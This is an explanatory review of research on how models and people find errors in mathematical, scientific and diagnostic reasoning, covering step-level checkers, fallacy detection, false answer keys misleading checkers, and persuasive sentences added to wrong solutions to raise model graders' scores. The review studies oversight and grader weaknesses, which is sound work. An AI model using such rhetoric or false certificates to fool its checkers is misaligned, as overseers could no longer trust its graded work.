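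An invented fact can sound obvious. In one problem about choosing blocks whose total weight falls within a given range, the model reasoned that any two different totals must differ by at least 1 because every block weighs at least 1. Two blocks weighing 1 and 1.5 refute this, but a reader has to think of that counterexample.

The error types also overlap. In another problem, the model had to prove that every polynomial with certain symmetries is built from one particular expression. It showed that the expression has those symmetries, then asserted that every polynomial with them is built from it. Mahdavi and colleagues call this begging the question. It could equally be labeled as proving only one direction of an equivalence, which *AdvancedMathBench* lists as a separate kind of fatal error. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, though the team's leader reviewed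 the labels for consistency.

The paper's explanation of one calculation mistake contains another. The task is to find the largest possible product of three positive numbers that add up to 6. The flawed solution reaches 4. The explanation gives the correct bound as 27, but the bound is actually 8, from 2 × 2 × 2.

The five models include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Current models do much better on olympiad problems, so the mix of errors has probably changed. *IMProofBench* (2025) is a benchmark of research-level proofs in which the question writers marked the errors in newer models' answers. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and incorrect implications, were the most common type and appeared in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Every other type appeared in fewer than 20%.

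Many errors classed as logical may be gaps in knowledge. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) also found that logical errors were the most common kind, especially inferences that the stated reasons didn't support. When the researchers supplied relevant lemmas (intermediate results that a proof can build on), both logical errors and hallucinations fell sharply. Generic instructions to reason step by step removed only some of the logical errors and made hallucinations more common.

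Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, tested whether wording reveals such gaps. They examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. Every proof relied on at least one important claim that it neither proved nor cited. They call this premise smuggling. One proof introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from it.

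The detector searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a model whether the claim needed support. It caught four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase. In one, Gemini applied a real theorem in a setting it doesn't cover. All five claims that the detector confirmed were genuine problems, but this is little evidence about how often it raises false alarms. A sixth flagged phrase introduced an elementary fact, but the software crashed before the model could judge it. Eight proofs are also a very small sample, and the reference labels come from a single manual audit.

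### Errors in diagnosing a cloud failure

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied a practical task outside mathematics. When one component of a cloud computing system fails, others that depend on it also raise alerts, and an engineer has to work out where the failure began. Riddell and colleagues gave this task to six open models and sorted their reasoning failures into 16 types.

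Only one type, "invalid inference pattern", covers formal and informal fallacies. The others include citing an alert that doesn't exist, misreading a metric, and blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it.

A few of the other error types resemble listed fallacies. Claiming a cause that the evidence doesn't support is a kind of false cause, and relying on too little evidence is close to hasty generalisation. Both belong to the group of failures that was most common on average, along with fabricated evidence and misordered events, while arithmetic errors were rare. To tell whether a cause is unsupported, however, a checker needs the alerts and a map of which components depend on which.

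The failures most clearly linked to a wrong diagnosis were settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. When one of these was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower. A detector that checks one argument at a time would probably miss most of them, because they show up only over many steps.

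GPT-5 labelled 3,073 traces for this study. Two of the researchers checked 30 of them, and the reported kappa is 0.92, far above the figures for most fallacy datasets. However, GPT-5's existing labels may have influenced the researchers' judgments.

### How much a fallacy label covers

None of these studies gives the share of errors that a fallacy label would cover, and that share depends on how loosely we use the term. In the cloud study, the label would cover one of the 16 error types. *From Proof to Program* (2025) sorts mathematical errors into four categories, including "logical fallacies or unjustified leaps". That category would cover many errors, because an unjustified leap could be almost any missing step.

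There is also little evidence that labellers agree on the type of error. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as unjustified uses of lemmas in solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Two experts gave the same mark out of 7 to 58% of the solutions and came within one mark on 85%, but these figures measure agreement on grades rather than on error types.

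*LeanPRM* (2026) labels errors without human annotators by checking the steps in Lean. Its six types of mathematical error include invalid inequality bounds, missing cases and faulty algebraic identities. In an audit, 13 of 30 steps labeled as mathematical errors were sound. Most of these had failed in Lean for purely formal reasons.

### Claims that misuse a scientific paper

Some flaws have a familiar form, but a reader can spot them only by knowing what the cited source contains. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) contains 184 such arguments, collected from HealthFeedback, an organisation that checks health claims. In one, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 is based on a real study in which chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection. But the study used cell cultures and an earlier coronavirus, SARS-CoV-1. Reaching the conclusion requires assuming that a drug that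 works in cells will work in people. This is a fallacy of composition, the inference that something is true of a whole because it is true of a part.

The dataset divides each argument into the false claim, an accurate statement of a finding from the paper, and the gaps between the two. There are 435 gaps in total. For each gap, a model also receives the detail that exposes it, such as the use of cell cultures. The model must write the missing false premise and pick one of nine fallacy types. In an easier version, it receives the false premise and only picks the type.

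| Task | LLaMA 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the false premise and pick the type: type correct | 22% | 32% |
| Pick the type for a false premise supplied by annotators | 65% | 77% |

Random guessing picked the right type 13% of the time in the harder version. Annotators agreed moderately on types, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52. On average, each annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument.

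GPT-4 was better at explaining the flaw than you would expect from its 32% score. People who reviewed a sample of its answers estimated that 87% of the premises it wrote with its better prompt would bridge the gap in the argument, but only about half the answers also named a fallacy type that fit. A judge would probably learn more from "this assumes that people respond like cells in a dish" than from "fallacy of composition".

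MISSCI describes the crucial detail in plain words, which real papers often don't. A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), replaced the plain descriptions with passages from the papers for 114 of the arguments. One passage mentions "Vero E6 cells", from which a reader has to infer that no patients took part. With its best prompt for each version, GPT-4 Turbo identified 33% of the gaps from the plain descriptions and 25% from the passages. The researchers had already picked out the relevant passages, so a system that had to search the whole paper would probably do worse.

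MISSCI contains no accurate claims, so a model that reported a fallacy in every claim would not score lower for it. In preliminary tests for the follow-up, models reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true ones. They probably did so partly because the prompts were for identifying which fallacy applied, not whether there was one.

Access to the paper could make models accept more false claims. When Glockner and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the false claims without evidence, it called 4% of them true. When they added passages from the misused papers, it called 27% true. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 8% to 44%. These models are old, and stronger ones may make this error less often. But *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a later study of scientific fact-checking, found that the accuracy of models' verdicts substantially overstates the quality of their reasoning.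 It also found that many explanations that differed from the experts' were valid.

### What synthetic training data adds

MISSCI is too small to train a model on, so *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) generates training data from MISSCI's 30 development arguments. Software retrieves the five passages in each cited paper that are closest to the claim, and GPT-5 uses them to write new false premises, each with a fallacy type. Poliakov and Shvai fine-tuned several small models on this data and tested them on arguments about other papers.

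| Model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.218 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.334 | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 0.550 | 0.705 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.553 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 0.649 | – |

The content of the examples mattered. In a smaller experiment with 299 examples, Phi-4's score rose from 0.550 to 0.622. When the researchers replaced the text with meaningless filler and kept the labels, the score fell to 0.512.

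All these scores are for the easier task, in which annotators supply the false premise, so they have already done the part that requires the paper. The gains were also uneven. LLaMA 2 13B's F1 for the fallacy of exclusion (leaving out critical information) rose from 0.110 to 0.954, while its F1 for false equivalence fell from 0.614 to 0.479. Annotators often used exclusion as a fallback when no other type fitted. A near-perfect score on such a vague category probably means that the model learned the wording of those premises in MISSCI.

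### Which errors fallacy methods could reach

A checker can detect an error if the text itself contains the necessary information. The table sorts the errors by this criterion.

| Error | What exposes it | Could a fallacy detector reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the conclusion | The argument's own text | Yes, if it can recognise sound induction |
| Reversing a rule that the text states | The argument's own text | Yes |
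| Generalising from a few cases | The text, and whether the cases cover everything | Often |
| Asserting a key claim without support | The text, if a phrase such as "clearly" marks the gap | Partly; it can't tell whether the claim is false |
| Ignoring the limits of a cited study | The study | Only if it also has the study |
| Applying a theorem outside its conditions | The theorem's conditions | Not from the form |
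| Relying on a false or invented fact | Subject knowledge or a reliable source | Not from the form |
| Getting a sum wrong | Calculation | No |

A strong language model might catch errors in the lower rows even if its prompt only mentions fallacies, because it can do calculus and multiplication. The list of fallacies would then add little, and simply asking the model to check each step might work just as well.

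Critical questions could be more useful than fallacy names here. Walton's questions for expert opinion have a natural counterpart for theorems, which is to ask whether the case meets the theorem's conditions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose a second pass that checks this each time a proof invokes a named theorem. They estimate that it would have caught three of the four proofs that their phrase search missed, but they haven't tested it.

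## How well models find errors in technical reasoning

Researchers can ask a model to find the first false step in a solution instead of giving it a list of fallacies. The model reads a problem and a numbered solution, then names the earliest step that contains a false assertion or reports that there is none. For the hall problem, the correct answer is step 2, which gives 80% of 180 as 134.

A fallacy detector checks only for the fallacies on its list, so even a perfect one would pass this solution. A step-level checker can flag errors outside such a list, but it needs subject knowledge. It also has to mark where the error is, which lets researchers see whether it found the actual mistake.

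Researchers still have to decide what counts as a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) counts any false claim, even one that the model later corrects, but not a plausible step that merely lacks a justification. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counts steps without enough support and every step that builds on an earlier mistake. Under its rules, steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the hall solution are wrong, though step 2 is still the first mistake.

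### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to score two things separately: whether a model correctly calls a solution sound or flawed, and whether it identifies the error that an expert found. The flaws in its five datasets come from different places:

- In medicine, they are in a GPT-4 model's own answers to exam questions, most of which it got wrong. Clinicians explained the problems.
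- In science, experts wrote or revised flawed solutions to graduate-level questions. They aimed to fool non-experts who had a search engine and a calculator.
- In a set of university-level questions that mostly require theorems, a GPT-4 model planted an error in each correct solution, and the researchers reviewed the results.
- In programming, models wrote arguments for and against the correctness of 648 Python programs.
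- In law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with a strict grammar), experts commented on every sentence of model-written arguments.

The table shows the best result by any model on each task. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Verdict scores are F1, with sound solutions as the positive class.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, expert | Right error named, best model | Right error named, expert |
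|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79% (a model with the correct solution) |
| Theorems | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91% (a model with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but bad reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
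| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The models beat the medical experts by a wide margin, but those experts are a weak baseline. Each question went to one outside clinician, and Recchia and colleagues report that these clinicians agreed with the dataset only 54% of the time. No person did the science or theorem tasks unaided. The figures in the last column come from o3, which was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one. Another model judged whether two explanations described the same error, and its judgments may have been biased towards some styles of explanation.

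A verdict alone can be misleading, as results from older models show. On the science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96% of the flawed solutions but named the first error the expert had marked in only 53% of them. It also flagged 62% of the sound solutions.

Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for bad reasons. One program in the dataset should print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before, so it can print too few when there is a tie. An argument might correctly say that this program has a bug but wrongly blame the sorting. The best model found the flaw in 40% of such arguments, and one programmer's comments matched another's only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues read through the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct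 conclusions. The low agreement between programmers also suggests that it is often unclear which error to name in an explanation.

### Errors in long traces

The law, surgery and Lojban arguments in FindTheFlaws average 10 to 13 sentences, but reasoning traces can be far longer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning that average about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers used GPT-4 to help divide each trace into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors. A checker had to list all the faulty sections.

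GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 0.41 averaged over traces. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The best process reward model had an F1 of 0.29, DeepSeek-R1 0.28 and o1-preview 0.27. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Some of the patterns may last longer. Prompted models did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. Most models were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 0.36 on calculation errors and 0.23 on strategy errors. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues chose traces that were likely to contain errors, so the benchmark can't measure how often a checker would flag a trace with no errors.

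*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests checkers on records of AI agents using tools, also found lower accuracy on longer records. On the longest quarter, accuracy at naming the first error was 11 to 22 points lower, while accuracy at judging individual steps was 4 to 13 points lower. Accuracy generally fell less for frontier models than for small ones.

### Proofs by stronger models

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent competition problems, most of which called for open-ended answers such as proofs. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 42% of the steps wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the 29 checkers.

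| Checker | Each step | Whole solution | First false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the last column, a checker gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first false step, so a program that approved every step would score 0.5. Llama came close to doing that, and its scores imply that it identified the first false step in only about 1% of the flawed solutions. Weak checkers generally failed by approving nearly every step.

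Easier benchmarks had hidden this weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78 on ProcessBench and 37 on Hard2Verify for the same task and measure. (This measure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, so a checker can't do well by approving everything.)

GPT-5 and Gemini also did better when they were instructed to label every step and the researchers took the first one they rejected. GPT-5's score for finding the first false step rose from 0.71 to 0.77, and Gemini's rose from 0.52 to 0.66. Longer thinking also helped, but taking a majority vote among many quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly did.

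The results for newer models cover only verdicts on whole proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 0.77 for Qwen3.5-35B to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points. The prompt generally made models reject sound proofs, perhaps because a step that looks wrong on its own can make sense within the whole proof.

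Naik and colleagues also looked at how checkers come to accept bad proofs. Sometimes a checker repeats the flawed reasoning and accepts it. Other times it detects a gap, makes up an argument to fill it, and passes the proof.

Checkers can guard against excessive strictness by rechecking suspected errors. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tries to confirm each one before it rejects a proof. In a set of 21 research-level proofs, it failed to verify three of the valid ones.

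### Checking physics with and without the answer

Benchmarks come with answer keys, and researchers often show the key to the checker. An overseer of new work usually has no key. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much difference this makes, using 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, and nobody planted any errors. Of the 237 traces:

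- 130 had a right answer and no error
- 83 had a wrong answer
- 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

Physicists labelled 174 of the traces, and two language models separately debated the labels for all of them. The lead author then settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time.

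Eight models then checked the traces under several conditions. When the researchers told a checker that the reference answer was known to be correct, they also warned it that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column is the share of the 107 flawed traces in which the checker named exactly the right step.

| What the checker sees | Balanced accuracy | First false step named |
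|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| The whole trace, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The trace and an answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The trace and an answer certified as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The trace alone, then the certified answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Hiding the later steps made checkers slightly worse. Labelling every step helped in Hard2Verify, but those checkers had the whole solution, so the two results are consistent. A checker given one step at a time can also raise a false alarm at each step.

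The averages conceal enormous differences between models. These are the results without the answer:

| Checker | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3, low thinking | 39% | 10% | 0.644 |
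| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.844 |

DeepSeek caught the most errors only because it flagged almost everything. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the only model here whose flags would be of much use to a judge if errors were rare. If 50 of 1,000 items are again flawed, then at the rates in the table Fable 5 would catch about 36 of them and raise about 37 false alarms, so about half its flags would be right. For the best fallacy detector in the earlier comparison, that share was 31%, though it was tested on everyday arguments.

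### Why comparing answers scores so well

A program could beat the average checker without reading any of the reasoning, although it couldn't identify which step is wrong. Suppose it flags a trace whenever the final answer differs from the certified one. It passes all 130 sound traces and flags the 83 with wrong answers, but it misses the 24 with right answers and bad reasoning. It therefore catches 83 of 107 flawed traces, or 77.6%. Averaging that with its 100% success rate on sound traces gives 0.888, compared with the models' average of 0.796 with the same information.

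The models seem to have used the answer in much the same way. Certification raised the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces with right answers, the share they flagged fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few traces, the drop could be due to chance (the confidence interval for the change runs from −20 to +3 points), but there is no sign of improvement.

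The answer did help models name the right step more often. It also raised the share of flawed traces in which they blamed a step after the first false one, from 21% to 35%. The models may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models 82 traces with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. Fable 5, the best checker when given no answer, went from flagging 83% of the traces to 19%.

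The false certificate even overrode correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a checker had named exactly the right step when not given an answer. Checkers passed only two of these traces when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one.

The researchers also gave checkers a wrong answer for 50 sound traces. The flag rate rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge reading those reports would have seen a specific, sound step described as wrong.

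Certified answers can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. Using the uncorrected answers could have rewarded checkers for approving bad physics.

The evidence on right answers with bad reasoning is thin, because only two of the 24 traces had an error in reasoning that the answer depended on. In one of them, the question was partly about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lowers", reasoning that the amplitude decreases, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In eight of the other traces, the error was in an abandoned approach or the model later repaired it. In seven it was in a side remark, and in seven it was a numerical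 or algebraic slip that didn't affect the result.

The lead author also had to set the first false step in 16 of the 24 traces, and the labellers knew the reference answers, which could have made them miss errors too. Fable 5 had accidentally helped settle about three disputed labels, though leaving it out doesn't change the main result. The false-certificate experiment avoids most of these problems because it changes only the answer supplied with each trace. None of the errors in the study were attempts to deceive a checker, so the scores don't show how well these models would catch deliberate sabotage.

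### Adding argument structure or fallacy names

Researchers have measured how much adding argument structure improves step-level checkers. Premise linking improved GPT-4o's detection of false steps in grade-school problems by only seven points. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses more structure. A language model rewrites a proof as small modules in ordinary language, each stating its premises, conclusion and proof, and listing the other modules it uses. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the ones it relies on are correct. A final stage decides which of the reported errors are serious.

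One of their examples shows why this can work. A proof establishes that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module treats this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker had the original result written out among the premises, and it caught the mistake. In a long proof, a reader might have to turn back several pages to compare the two statements.

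Barkallah and colleagues tested this method with GPT-5.4 mini and compared it with asking the same model to check the original text, running each up to eight times per proof. On Hard2Verify, both found about 90% of the false steps, but the structured method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected, it also found significantly more of the errors. The method uses extra model calls for rewriting and filtering, so the explicit premises may not account for all of the gain. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a method close to argument mining can help a checker find technical errors.

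The benefit depends on the model doing the checking. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a method that checks whether each claim follows from earlier ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the method did better on DeltaBench than the others compared, including a single judgment of the whole trace. It did worse than a simpler check when run with the small Qwen3-4B, because that model tended to label the next claim as following regardless of its content.

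Links can also spread a checker's own mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a trace that relied on the claim that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The claim is true for positive integers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6), but their software found a similar statement on the web, wrongly took it as a refutation, and flagged 18 steps in a row that depended on the claim. A person could follow the whole run back to one bad flag, which is easier than reviewing 18 unrelated ones.

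None of these studies measures the effect of giving a step-level checker a list of fallacies. Naik and colleagues came closest by combining five runs of a general prompt with seven specialised prompts, including ones that check whether each step follows and whether the proof uses theorems properly. The system accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 runs did. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 0.755 to 0.852. But the specialised prompts describe ways to check a proof and don't ask the model to name a fallacy, and some of the gain probably comes from the voting.

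Fallacy names might still help with particular errors. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and treated them as equal everywhere. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. A prompt that warned about proof by example might have led it to recheck the step. To test this, researchers would need to run the same checker on the same traces with and without the warning, and count false alarms as well as errors found.

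In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 traces and recorded, among other things, the type of each error. Two categories accounted for 74.5% of the 98 judgments, and the researchers dropped the question from the main study. Perhaps most of the errors really were of two kinds, but a judge would still learn little about what had gone wrong or where to look from a label that is usually one of two.

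## How bad arguments sway human and model judges

A fallacy warning is meant to make a judge give an argument less weight. This helps only if judges who recognise a fallacy are less likely to fall for it, and if the fallacy itself would have persuaded them. Most experiments on persuasion record whether a judge changed an answer, but not whether the judge noticed a flaw in the argument.

### Arguing models out of facts they know

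*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions. Each question comes with about ten arguments for a wrong answer, each using a different fallacy. One question asks for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. One of the arguments for silicon is a hasty generalisation that it must dominate the crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

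The test has three stages:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends.
2. The model reads the bare claim that silicon is the most abundant element. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three rounds of fallacious argument and answers the question again after each one.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then accepts the bare claim on 10 of those. The other 70 go to the third stage. After three rounds, the model still gives the right answer on 50, is unsure on 6, and has switched to the wrong answer on 14. Shen and colleagues count an unsure answer as resistance, so the score is (50 + 6) / 70, or 0.80.

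The first two stages remove questions whose answers the model never knew or would have abandoned even without an argument, so each model's score comes from a different set of questions. The table gives scores after three rounds as percentages, averaged over the benchmark's four question sets.

| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Hasty generalisation | Slippery slope | All ten types |
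|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 44 | 59 | 66 | 75 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29 | 57 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 59 | 40 | 76 | 73 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 78 | 67 | 88 | 91 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 94 | 88 | 89 |

All these models are far behind current ones. Larger models in the same family did better, so today's best models would probably score higher.

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort, but their results only partly support this. The Llama models had most trouble with equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, and with straw men, which distort the opposing view. But red herrings and personal attacks are also meant to distract, and the largest Llama model resisted both about 90% of the time. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority. On one set of questions, prompting it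 to reason step by step raised its scores by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies but lowered its score for appeals to authority by 2 points.

A more serious problem with reading these scores as resistance to fallacies is that the second stage tests only the bare claim, while the third adds invented evidence and a fallacy at the same time. Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 invent "pseudo-facts" to support each wrong answer, and the models that wrote the arguments used these along with real facts from Wikipedia. A model might switch to silicon because it believed a made-up geological survey, and its reasoning from that survey might be sound. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to put the same invented facts into arguments with no fallacy. The invented evidence may also explain GPT-4's trouble with appeals to authority, since the experts cited may be made up too.

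LoFa builds on an earlier benchmark, LOGICOM, from Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* In LOGICOM, GPT-3.5 tried to persuade another model of 200 claims on controversial topics, over as many as ten rounds. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's replies to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 came to agree with about 29% of the claims without the helper and 37% with it. For GPT-4, the figures were 37% and 67%. (The paper's headline says that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these averages work out at about 28% and 81%.)

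The claims were opinions, such as that it should be illegal to declaw a cat. A model that changes its answer on such a claim hasn't gone from right to wrong, so LOGICOM can show that a model is easy to persuade but not that it has made an error. The helper's instructions also listed "false information" among the fallacies it could use, so LOGICOM has the same confound as LoFa.

In LOGICOM, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a fallacy on request and then, as the other debater, accepted it without objection. Being able to produce a fallacy evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will detect one during another task.

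### What readers notice in flawed reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested different kinds of flaw separately and asked people directly whether they had noticed one. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "clearly" or "might".

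| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the model (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but a missing step leaves nothing to point to. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also fill in the step themselves, assuming it was too obvious to state, and never ask whether it is true. Some omissions may have been harmless shortcuts, though, in which case readers were right not to object.

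Readers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures seem to include the sound explanations, because the error-report rate for the three flawed types alone averages about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Tone had almost no effect on agreement or trust.

Readers who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23). Those who reported a flaw gave an average trust rating of 1.99. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that noticing a flaw protects readers, since people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for something wrong.

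Models also overlooked missing steps more often than contradictions. Six models that can read images caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. In a repeat test with five attempts per item, contradictions were caught every time and missing steps in 28% of attempts. The verdicts were moral judgments about pictures, so the exact rates may not carry over to technical work, but a proof that skips the one step that fails would seem to pose the same difficulty.

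### Rhetoric added to wrong mathematics

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of rhetoric on model judges by using mathematics problems, where a solution's correctness doesn't depend on who approves of it. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six benchmarks, and 14 models marked them from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive sentences to the solutions without changing the mathematics.

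Several of the seven techniques are textbook fallacies. "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" is an appeal to authority, and "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution" is an appeal to the majority. The consistency technique is a claim that the judge has approved similar reasoning before. The table shows the average change in score across the six benchmarks.

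| Judge | Original score | Authority | Majority | Consistency | Pity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.1 | +5% | +1% | +5% | −1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.4 | +1% | 0% | +4% | −2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | −1% | −5% | +2% | −2% |

GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and lower scores in the other 28, so Hwang and colleagues' claim that all the judges are vulnerable is too strong for this model. It may have marked answers down for some of the rhetoric, as a sensible human marker would. Combining two techniques raised the scores given by one smaller Qwen model by as much as 10.6%, so the effects can add up.

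Even so, the changes are small, much smaller than the effect a false answer key has had on models checking physics. The largest change for a single technique in the published results raised GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-3.5 gave these wrong solutions more than 4 out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade it. Some credit for a partly correct solution may be fair, but if the judge missed the error, that was a bigger problem than its response to flattery.

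### Plain explanations work too

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric may sway model judges no more than an ordinary explanation does. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. Some answers came alone, and others came with a plain justification, a step-by-step rationale, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

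| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.60 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.59 |
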